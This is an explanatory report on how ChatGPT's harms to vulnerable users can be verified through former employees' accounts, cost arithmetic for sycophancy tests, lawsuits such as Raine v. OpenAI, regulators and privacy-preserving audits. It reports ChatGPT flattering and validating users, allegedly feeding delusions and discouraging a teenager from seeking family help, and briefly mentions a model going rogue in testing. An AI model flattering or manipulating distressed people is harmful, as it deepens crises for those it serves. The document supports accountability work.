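His direct knowledge of product safety probably dates from even earlier. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he describes four successive jobs: working on product safety, leading the deployment of GPT-4 up to the first approvals, working on tests for dangerous capabilities, and researching AI agents and how to prepare for more powerful AI. When he arrived in December 2020, OpenAI had no content policy, and its content filter was "really, really inaccurate". He adjusted the filter's thresholds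 and later helped to replace it. These details explain why the company felt unable to manage erotica in 2021, but they are little evidence of how well its filters worked in 2025.

In the interview, Adler also recalls first-hand that when another developer allowed a use without a particular safeguard, OpenAI took that into account in deciding whether to allow it too. He warns listeners that his account of the split that led to the founding of Anthropic is second-hand.

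In his statement on leaving, he called the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, "a very risky gamble". He did not publicly take up ChatGPT's treatment of distressed users until later, so it would be a mistake to cite his resignation as a protest against it.

### Checking each kind of claim

Former employees tend to combine accounts of what they witnessed, technical judgements that anyone can test, and demands for disclosure. Adler's essay contains all three.

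| Adler's statement | Kind | How somebody could check it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30% of one game's conversations were lewd | Seen inside | Find the original analysis, or ask the customer and his colleagues |
| OpenAI banned erotica because of users' attachments | Seen inside | Read the messages and draft policies from the debate |
| A test for sycophancy costs under $10 | Technical judgement | Run one and add up the bill |
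| OpenAI hasn't shown that it "mitigated" the risks | Technical judgement | Give old and new versions of the app the same test |
| OpenAI should report every quarter | Demand for disclosure | Ask whether it has the data, and whether the figures would settle anything |

Adler gave the interview five months before Altman's announcement, so he didn't invent his interest in AI erotica to attack the new policy. The interview is also consistent with his account of 2021, but both come from him, so it doesn't independently confirm that account. A former colleague who took the other side in the debate could provide better confirmation.

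Even if Adler's account of the 2021 episode is accurate, it concerns a different product and a much weaker model. The episode matters mainly because it suggests that OpenAI knew about intense attachments four years before the delusion cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in autumn 2024. The gap between 2021 and that study is harder to defend if Adler's account is accurate.

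A demand for disclosure can be badly designed. Suppose OpenAI reported each quarter what share of users showed signs of suicidal planning, and the figure fell from 0.15 to 0.10 per cent. That might be real progress, or a revised detector might be catching 60 per cent of cases where the old one caught 90 (0.15 × 60 / 90 = 0.10). A company that expects bad headlines every three months has a reason to prefer the less sensitive detector. Quarterly reports would therefore need a fixed definition of these signs and an outsider to measure the detector's errors each time.

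OpenAI has since released some before-and-after results from its own tests of safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one chat to another. It reported in 2026 that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures describe how well ChatGPT replies in the company's tests, but they don't show the trend in the number of users in crisis, which Adler had found missing.

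### What ten dollars buys

Adler's claim about cost is easy to test with arithmetic. OpenAI's current chat-latest endpoint costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Suppose a tester sends 500 short questions designed to invite flattery, each with 300 tokens of input and 200 of reply:

- Input: 500 × 300 = 150,000 tokens, or $0.75.
- Replies: 500 × 200 = 100,000 tokens, or $3.00.
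- Grading by a model at the same price, with 700 tokens to read and 10 to write for each reply: about $1.90.

The total is about $5.65, so Adler is right. With 500 answers, the tester could estimate the rate of sycophancy on such questions to within about 4 percentage points, enough to notice a large change between two model versions.

Long conversations cost more because the program must resend the whole history at every turn. With 200 tokens per user message and 300 per reply, a 20-turn conversation uses 99,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens, which costs about 68 cents. Ten dollars would pay for 14 such conversations, not counting the cost of grading. That might be enough to detect a very flattering model, but it is too few to measure a rare failure.

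Given the low price, cost is a weak excuse for OpenAI not testing for sycophancy. But a test might not have stopped the release, since someone would also have had to decide in advance how much sycophancy was too much.

### What staff told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries had much more recent inside information from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, published in November 2025.

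Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe events inside OpenAI before the flattering update that Adler couldn't have seen. Staff called that version HH. Before the full release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave it what the company calls a "vibe check". The team found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway because it had done well on performance metrics.

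As testimony, this is strong because it is specific, it comes from several people, and OpenAI could disprove it from its own message archive if it were false. It also fits the company's admission that it had no test for sycophancy. But the employees describe a complaint that HH was cloying and overeager, which falls short of a warning that it would feed delusions. Nothing in the account shows that the people who approved the release expected anyone to be hurt. A ten-dollar test might have helped by giving the team a number to consider alongside the metrics.

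In the second episode, after the study with MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes, safety researchers suggested reminding users to take breaks. According to three employees, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed and was revived only months later, after reports of severe harm. The sceptics had a point, since the link may not be causal. But a reminder takes little effort to add and is unlikely to hurt anybody, so the company didn't need strong evidence to try one.

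Forty interviews make the article as a whole more reliable, but each claim depends on its own witnesses. These two episodes rest on three people each, and three people who heard the same story from one colleague would amount to one source. The article isn't one-sided, since its introduction states that OpenAI has now made the chatbot safer.

### The people who read flagged conversations

The Pulitzer Center's account of the OpenAI team that can't keep up with disturbing conversations includes Sarah, who used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

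A company can check a claim like this more easily than almost any other, because "can't keep up" has an exact meaning for a queue. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 conversations a day and filters flag 1,100. The backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 10,000 after 100 days. If the team reads in order of arrival, a newly flagged conversation then waits ten days. So a slightly understaffed team can reach someone in danger far too late. Reviewing urgent cases first would help those people, if the filter can tell which cases are urgent.

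OpenAI could answer the criticism by publishing the typical time between when a conversation is flagged and when a person reads it, along with the time for the slowest 5 per cent. A former reviewer can describe what the work was like when she did it, but she can't know whether the company has since hired more people.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI on 3 October 2026 in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked there for three and a half years and so, unlike Adler, was at the company throughout 2025. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its most capable models.

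Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) explains that layers of backup and slow planning at these plants keep one human mistake from leading to disaster.

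Most of Robinson's warnings are about more powerful AI. The example in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) is OpenAI's failure to prevent its AI from going rogue during testing, which is unrelated to a chatbot agreeing with a distressed user. Chat logs also couldn't confirm or refute Robinson's warning that capabilities are advancing faster than the understanding of alignment, the field that tries to make AI act in line with human goals.

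Robinson's criticism of trial and error also applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI released the flattering update, discovered the problem and withdrew it, which fits the pattern he describes. Whether trial and error was unreasonable in that case depends on how bad the failures are and how quickly the company can reverse them. OpenAI can withdraw a bad chatbot version within days, whereas no update can undo a nuclear accident. But a new version reaches hundreds of millions of people almost at once, and withdrawing it comes too late for anyone already harmed. It would be useful to list the serious problems in each launch and record how many OpenAI's testers had found beforehand. Robinson might know this for 12 launches, though confidentiality terms could prevent him from sharing it.

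An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Constantin provides some support for this, noting that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model that same week after it failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The reply, like most of Robinson's essay, is about capable models in general, so neither helps much in investigating a particular user's breakdown.

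### Departures elsewhere

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she argued that users have entrusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor" and compared the company's path to Facebook's. OpenAI says that it will label ads and that they won't influence responses. Hitzig doesn't expect the promise to last, because of the financial incentives.

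Hitzig's criticism is about the product, and outsiders can test part of it. They could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, and count how often the replies recommend an advertiser's product. Accounts without ads often have a different subscription and perhaps a different model, so testers would need to repeat the comparison and watch for changes over time. Finding no difference today wouldn't refute her prediction about what the company will do later.

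Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, left the same week. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he warned that "the world is in peril" and described how hard it is to let values govern actions. He gave no specific reason for leaving. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* treats both resignations as a sign that commercial pressure may be overriding safety, but only Hitzig made a claim specific enough to check. Sharma's research is much better evidence than his letter. He was the lead author of *Who's in Charge?*, which looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million Claude conversations and gives definitions and rates that others can criticise.

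Robinson's complaint resembles one Jan Leike made about OpenAI in 2024, when he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike led research on controlling future AI, while Robinson worked on transparency. Similar criticisms from different teams, two years apart, make a general problem with OpenAI's priorities more believable, though Robinson had probably read Leike's statement.

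### Motives and selection

Some readers distrust people who criticise an AI company only after leaving it rich. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports that, after Robinson's essay, one online commenter proposed that everyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The request is sensible, but the answers would be harder to interpret. A critic who still holds shares loses money if the criticism hurts the company, which suggests they are sincere. One who has sold them all no longer risks that loss, which may explain the timing of the criticism but doesn't make it false. Someone who joins a competitor or makes a living from commentary has a clearer reason to exaggerate. Adler writes a newsletter about AI risks, and he joined 11 other former employees in a court brief arguing that OpenAI's nonprofit should keep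 control of the company.

Selection bias is a bigger problem than money. Suppose that even at a well-run company, one employee in 1,000 resigns each year and denounces it in the press. A company with 3,000 employees would then produce at least one critic in about 95 per cent of years (1 − 0.999^3,000). The existence of a critic is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless. Satisfied employees who stay rarely write essays, and current staff who disagree with the company may be afraid to.

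Departure rates are harder to dismiss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Anyone with old staff lists could check that figure and compare it with turnover in other teams. Because those staff worked on risks from future AI, a similar count for staff working on mental health and child safety would be more relevant to ChatGPT's users.

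The content of a statement also matters more than the speaker's job title. A vague claim like "The culture is broken" is compatible with almost anything that might happen at a company. It would be foolish to invent a specific claim like "The tone team opened a Slack channel about this version before release", because dozens of people and a searchable archive could contradict it.

### Confidentiality and the law

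Former employees may keep their criticism vague for legal reasons. They have usually promised to keep company information secret after they leave, so they can freely describe a company's culture but can't publish the documents that would prove their point. Outsiders often can't tell whether a general accusation is based on strong evidence or none. Adler avoided this problem with the Brooks case because Brooks was free to share the chat log and OpenAI had already published the classifiers.

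Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024 after they became public. Kokotajlo's refusal is a reason to believe he is sincere. People who left earlier may have kept quiet because of the terms, so their silence is hard to interpret.

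Speaking out can still be risky for people who handle sensitive information. In October 2026, 凤凰网 relayed a Wall Street Journal report that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had parted with them because they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, objected that the type of information matters a great deal and that the company hadn't disclosed it. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell a leak of trade secrets from an attempt to warn somebody. Bot Mutiny notes no reported connection with Robinson's resignation.

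California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI whistleblowers. Developers of the most advanced models may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a danger, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection has limits that matter for chatbot harm:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.
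- They must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. A newspaper essay doesn't count.
- The report must concern a breach of the law itself or a substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines that as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, through causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

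The law therefore suits concerns like Robinson's better than concerns like Adler's. If a chatbot worsened delusions in a thousand users, that would probably not be a single incident of the kind the statute lists. A reviewer who knew that conversations about suicide were waiting weeks for review might not be a covered employee.

She would have to rely on older rules. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any state or federal law to a government agency or a supervisor, and federal law protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer for that purpose. Both require her to believe that the company is breaking a law. If a slow review queue is dangerous but legal, she could lawfully raise it with her managers but might have no protected way to tell anyone else.

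## What contracts, courts and regulators let outsiders see

A court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records even if confidentiality terms stop its staff from publishing them. Lawyers and officials can therefore use lawsuits and inquiries to obtain evidence that a former employee couldn't safely show a journalist. But these processes are slow, and much of the evidence is never shared beyond the lawyers and officials involved. Users and researchers can get evidence sooner, but they get far less of it.

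### What a user can obtain

Anyone with a ChatGPT account can export their conversations and give the file to an investigator. The official export leaves out OpenAI's full system prompt, any internal safety flags and anything a human reviewer decided about the conversation. It also leaves out chats the user has deleted, and someone ashamed of a breakdown may well have deleted them.

Privacy law could fill some of these gaps. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. This probably includes any safety flag on their account, although companies can withhold some material to protect trade secrets. Canada has a similar right of access, so Allan Brooks could ask OpenAI whether a filter flagged his conversation in May 2025, which his chat log can't show. The request would cost little but would work only if OpenAI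 has kept the record.

### Testing under the terms of service

Researchers who test a chatbot app have to accept the same terms as other customers. OpenAI's terms forbid users from extracting replies automatically or getting around usage limits and safeguards. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid the use of bots and scripts outside the API.

For their comparison of apps and APIs, Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions in any three hours. They also paused for two hours whenever they hit a usage limit, partly to avoid setting off the companies' bot detection. At that rate, one account running continuously would take about six weeks to collect the study's 51,000 app replies. The legal alternative is to copy everything by hand, as the Princeton team did.

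Safety testers run an extra risk of losing their accounts, because a tester who plays a suicidal teenager or tries to get past a safeguard can look like a user who is breaking the rules. If the company closes the account halfway through, the tester can no longer compare the chatbot's responses over time. An outsider also can't tell whether the company closed the account because the tester broke the rules or because the results were embarrassing.

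In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test AI companies' products in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue these testers and not to suspend their accounts. OpenAI responded to a draft by extending the legal protection it already gave security researchers to academic research on model safety. The group still found the scope unclear, and a promise not to sue doesn't prevent a company from suspending an account. No large chatbot company appears to have adopted the whole proposal.

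In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent a letter to OpenAI and other AI companies calling for independent audits for sycophantic and delusional replies. They also asked the companies to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release, without retaliation, and publish the results without the company's approval. The attorneys general wanted commitments by 16 January 2026, but the letter was not legally binding.

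### The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for homework in 2024 and later confided in it. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The case illustrates what a lawsuit can reveal, because both sides can draw on the chat log and disagree about what it shows.

The family's lawyers quote the log at length in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. In the quoted passages, ChatGPT described itself as the one who had seen Adam's darkest thoughts and was "still your friend", and it advised him against opening up to his mother. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. The rest of the complaint draws on other kinds of source:

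| Allegation | Apparent source | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT discouraged Adam from seeking help from his family | The chat log | OpenAI's own copy of the conversations |
| OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm in May 2024 and February 2025 | The company's published rules for its models | Anyone can compare the versions, but only OpenAI knows when the models changed |
| OpenAI cut months of safety tests on GPT-4o to one week | Press reports | Test schedules and testimony from the testers |
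| OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm | No document cited | Moderation records from the time |

The flag counts could be the most damaging item, but they have the weakest support. According to the lawyers, 181 of the 377 flags had a confidence above 50 per cent and 23 had one above 90 per cent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. These numbers look like internal records, but OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run the chat log through it themselves. Some of their wording suggests they did. They write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed textbook warning signs", which describes an analysis OpenAI could have done.

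If the lawyers did produce the counts themselves, the numbers show what OpenAI was able to detect but not what it knew. Adler's classifiers had the same limitation in the Brooks case. The counts are still useful because even an alarm set at 90 per cent confidence would have gone off 23 times in about seven months, giving a reviewer plenty of chances to look. The number of false alarms the same setting would cause among hundreds of millions of other users is unknown. By the lawyers' account, the tool also missed an obvious warning, giving a risk score of zero to the last photograph Adam sent.

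### Allegations, documents and findings

Everything in a complaint is an allegation, a claim that one side promises to prove. The lawyers need some basis for it but don't have to attach the evidence. Documents produced in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each party can demand the other's evidence, are stronger. They are usually genuine but may show only part of what happened. A finding is what a judge or jury concludes after hearing both sides.

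The public record of *Raine* consists almost entirely of allegations and OpenAI's answers to them. In February 2026, an order by the Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), joined the case with 11 others, including Brooks's. OpenAI supported joining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a new judge could take over. In the meantime, the parties could not ask the court to settle discovery disputes, but they still had to negotiate in good faith about evidence they had already requested.

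MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that six months later, on 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. By October the proceeding had grown to 33 suits. No internal OpenAI document from discovery appears to have become public.

Joining the cases helps outsiders. The lawyers who asked for it expected discovery to involve terabytes of data, and 33 families shouldn't each have to fight for the same test results. But the Raines, who sued first, have to wait for everyone else. Courts also commonly let companies mark documents as confidential, so only the lawyers, their experts and the judge can read them. If the parties settle, the public may never see those documents, and the court will make no finding. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots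 play characters, has already settled several families' lawsuits, according to the Pulitzer Center.

An inquest can reach a finding without a trial. The Observer investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished mentions a March 2026 inquest in England into the death of a 16-year-old who had turned to ChatGPT beforehand. A coroner decides how somebody died but doesn't rule on liability, and may struggle to get records from a company based in California.

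### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raines in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its argument that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT didn't cause the death. The company made four main points, which Tuquero (2025) sets out in an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact:

- ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
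- He had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used it.
- He broke the terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
- The family quoted selectively. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, which means that the public can't read them.

The family's own complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports the point about earlier risk. But this doesn't settle whether ChatGPT made things worse, since a harmful reply may affect a vulnerable teenager most. The point about the terms may matter legally, but it has no bearing on what ChatGPT wrote or its effect. J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, called it disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability.

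The number of referrals is the strongest part of the defence, but it is compatible with the family's account, because ChatGPT could have recommended a helpline 100 times and still undermined that advice in its other replies. How much the referrals help the defence depends on when they came and what ChatGPT wrote next. ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so 100 referrals spread over the autumn would be much weaker evidence for the defence than 100 in the final weeks.

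Outsiders can't check this, or judge the charge of selective quotation, while the transcripts remain under seal. The court could help without publishing a teenager's private messages. A California judge can appoint a neutral expert to read the whole log and report how many replies each week referred Adam to help, how many discouraged him from seeking it, and how many did both.

### Who can get another person's log

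The Raines could access their son's conversations through his devices, but other plaintiffs have had to ask OpenAI. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his belief in a conspiracy against him. He had posted some of the conversations online, but when his mother's estate sued, its lawyers alleged that OpenAI had declined to provide the rest.

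The estate of the man who wrote the messages has also sued. Courthouse News reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let that case continue alongside the mother's case in the state court. The ruling was about which court should hear the claims, but it could affect access to the messages, because his estate has a more natural claim to them than the estate of someone he killed.

Most US states let an executor obtain the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if the person consented or a court orders it. Other digital files are easier to obtain. Legislators wrote these rules with email in mind, and it isn't clear whether chatbot messages count as communications or are more like a private notebook. European families can't rely on the GDPR's right to a copy of personal data, because that law doesn't protect the data of the dead.

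A court can act quickly when someone is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge gave OpenAI until 17 April, eight days after she sued, to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, even though he was alive and she wasn't the account holder. The parties in *Raine* spent months on procedure, and the difference suggests that urgency can matter more than who owns the account.

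The stalking case also shows why a chat log alone may not be enough. OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account when it first learned of the situation. But the woman alleged that the company had deactivated the account once before, after flagging it for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her lawyers would need OpenAI's moderation records to find out what its reviewers saw and why he was later able to use ChatGPT again, because the messages don't contain that information.

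### State attorneys general

Attorneys general can often demand documents before they sue. Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026, and the state sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits that eight more states filed on 14 October. The states filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers and large parts of their complaints' text, so the eight complaints are closer to one investigation than to eight independent ones.

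The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. The Raines have to connect ChatGPT's replies to their son's death, whereas a state alleging deception can focus on comparing the company's public claims with its test results, user complaints and staff messages. The states' cases may therefore be more likely to reveal what OpenAI knew and whether former employees have described its internal warnings accurately.

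Oregon followed on 17 November with a $2.035 billion suit in Multnomah County Circuit Court. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state also wants stronger safeguards. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield alleged that "OpenAI knows that ChatGPT is harming children". The announcement refers to multiple studies showing that ChatGPT exposes children to harmful messages. The studies can support the allegation of harm, but proving what OpenAI knew will take evidence from inside the company.

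At least ten states now have cases against OpenAI. In early December 2026, Oregon's case was less than three weeks old and the October group's cases were less than two months old, so none is likely to produce findings soon.

### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. The FTC asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they monitor it, and how they make money from users' engagement.

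Companies must answer such orders, so the FTC may already hold more comparable evidence than any outside researcher. But this is a study, not a prosecution, and the agency must protect confidential business information when it publishes. No findings appear to be public yet. The FTC ordered a similar study of social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would arrive in mid-2029.

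### Reports on crisis referrals

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. They must describe how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts and state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office will publish the data from them.

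A count of referrals alone is as hard to interpret as OpenAI's figures for teenagers were. If a company reports 1.2 million referrals, its chatbot might have had 2 million conversations that called for one and given it in 60 per cent of them. Or it might have had 1 million such conversations, given a referral in 90 per cent of them, and given another 300,000 to people who didn't need one. The chatbot in the second case is much better at referring people in a crisis, but the count is the same. Outsiders would learn more if the law also required companies to estimate how many conversations called for a referral, and required someone outside the company to check the estimate.

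Whether the law covers ChatGPT is also debatable. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and exempts some that are used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT does office work, but it also has memory and a conversational personality, and some users treat it as a friend. OpenAI could reasonably expect a dispute if it didn't report.

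### European access rules

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines in order to study risks to the public. The detailed rules, which have applied since October 2025, would suit research on chatbot harm well because they cover risks to mental health and to minors, and because a national regulator checks each request.

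The data-access rules in the EU's Digital Services Act don't apply to ChatGPT automatically. They cover only services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, which is above the threshold, but in late 2025 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Without a designation, researchers can't use the act to demand data from OpenAI.

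What researchers could access would also depend on the scope of any designation. A designation that covered only web search could exclude a month-long conversation about a user's supposed discovery if ChatGPT never searched the web during it. Researchers would then have access to the part of the product least relevant to most reported harms.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include deaths and serious harm to health. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, and researchers have no right to see them.

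### The privacy objection

People tell ChatGPT things they haven't told their families, and they often mention other people who never consented to being included. Removing names doesn't solve this, which is why the Stanford team keeps its longer logs private. Wider access to chat logs might also discourage someone from describing suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that would have directed them to help.

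Some users already object to outsiders' access to their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two people who say OpenAI misled them about their privacy, because outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. If outside companies do review these conversations, that weakens any argument that private chats must never leave OpenAI. But the complaint also shows a problem with asking the company to review more conversations for signs of danger, because more strangers would read users' private chats.

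Courts have sometimes put the need for evidence ahead of privacy. In the copyright dispute between OpenAI and news publishers, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. If one conversation in 10,000 showed signs of a delusion, the sample would contain about 2,000 such conversations. But the conversations date from 2022 to 2024, before most of the reported delusion cases, and the publishers' lawyers can't simply pass them on to psychiatrists because they received them for a copyright case.

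### Access without releasing the conversations

Researchers could answer many questions without taking any conversations away. One option is a secure room, either physical or a locked-down computer system, where approved researchers read or analyse the conversations and staff check that only summary results leave. Statistical agencies already let researchers study tax and health records this way. It would suit work that requires judgement, such as deciding whether a chatbot encouraged a belief or only discussed it. A few strangers would still read the messages, though, so clinicians with a professional duty of confidentiality would be the natural choice to read them.

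With company-run queries, nobody outside reads anything. A researcher writes a code and a program to apply it, the company runs the program on its stored conversations, and the researcher receives the totals. To prevent a small total from exposing anyone, the company can add a random amount to each count:

published count = true count + noise

A common method draws the noise so that the chance of it exceeding x in either direction is e^(−εx), where ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε at 0.1, the noise changes a count by less than 30 about 95 per cent of the time. That would make no practical difference to a count of 560,000 users, but it would hide whether a small town had three people in crisis or none. Researchers can't be allowed to keep repeating the same query, because averaging the answers would remove the noise.

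The researcher also has to trust the company to run the right program on the right data. An auditor could test this by entering invented conversations through ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who run the queries. If the program found 180 of 200 invented crises, its detection rate for such cases would be about 90 per cent, with a likely range of 85 to 94, though real crises might be harder to recognise.

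An audited summary would require the least new access. OpenAI would keep publishing its own estimates, and an outside auditor would check a random sample of the conversations behind them. Suppose the figure of 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania were an uncorrected count of flagged users. If clinicians read the conversations of 400 of them, chosen at random, and found real signs in 200, the corrected number would be about 280,000, give or take 27,000. The auditor would have to draw the sample from the complete list of flagged users and be free to publish the result. The audit would correct for false alarms but not for missed cases.

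These designs can measure how often something happens, but they can't resolve a case like Adam Raine's, which depends on one person's full conversation and the company's records about it. To see those, an investigator still needs a court order or consent from the user or someone entitled to act for them. A temporary legal duty to preserve records would help. Once OpenAI learned of a death or serious injury, it would have to keep the conversation log, the flags, the system prompt and the exact model version until a court decided who could see them.
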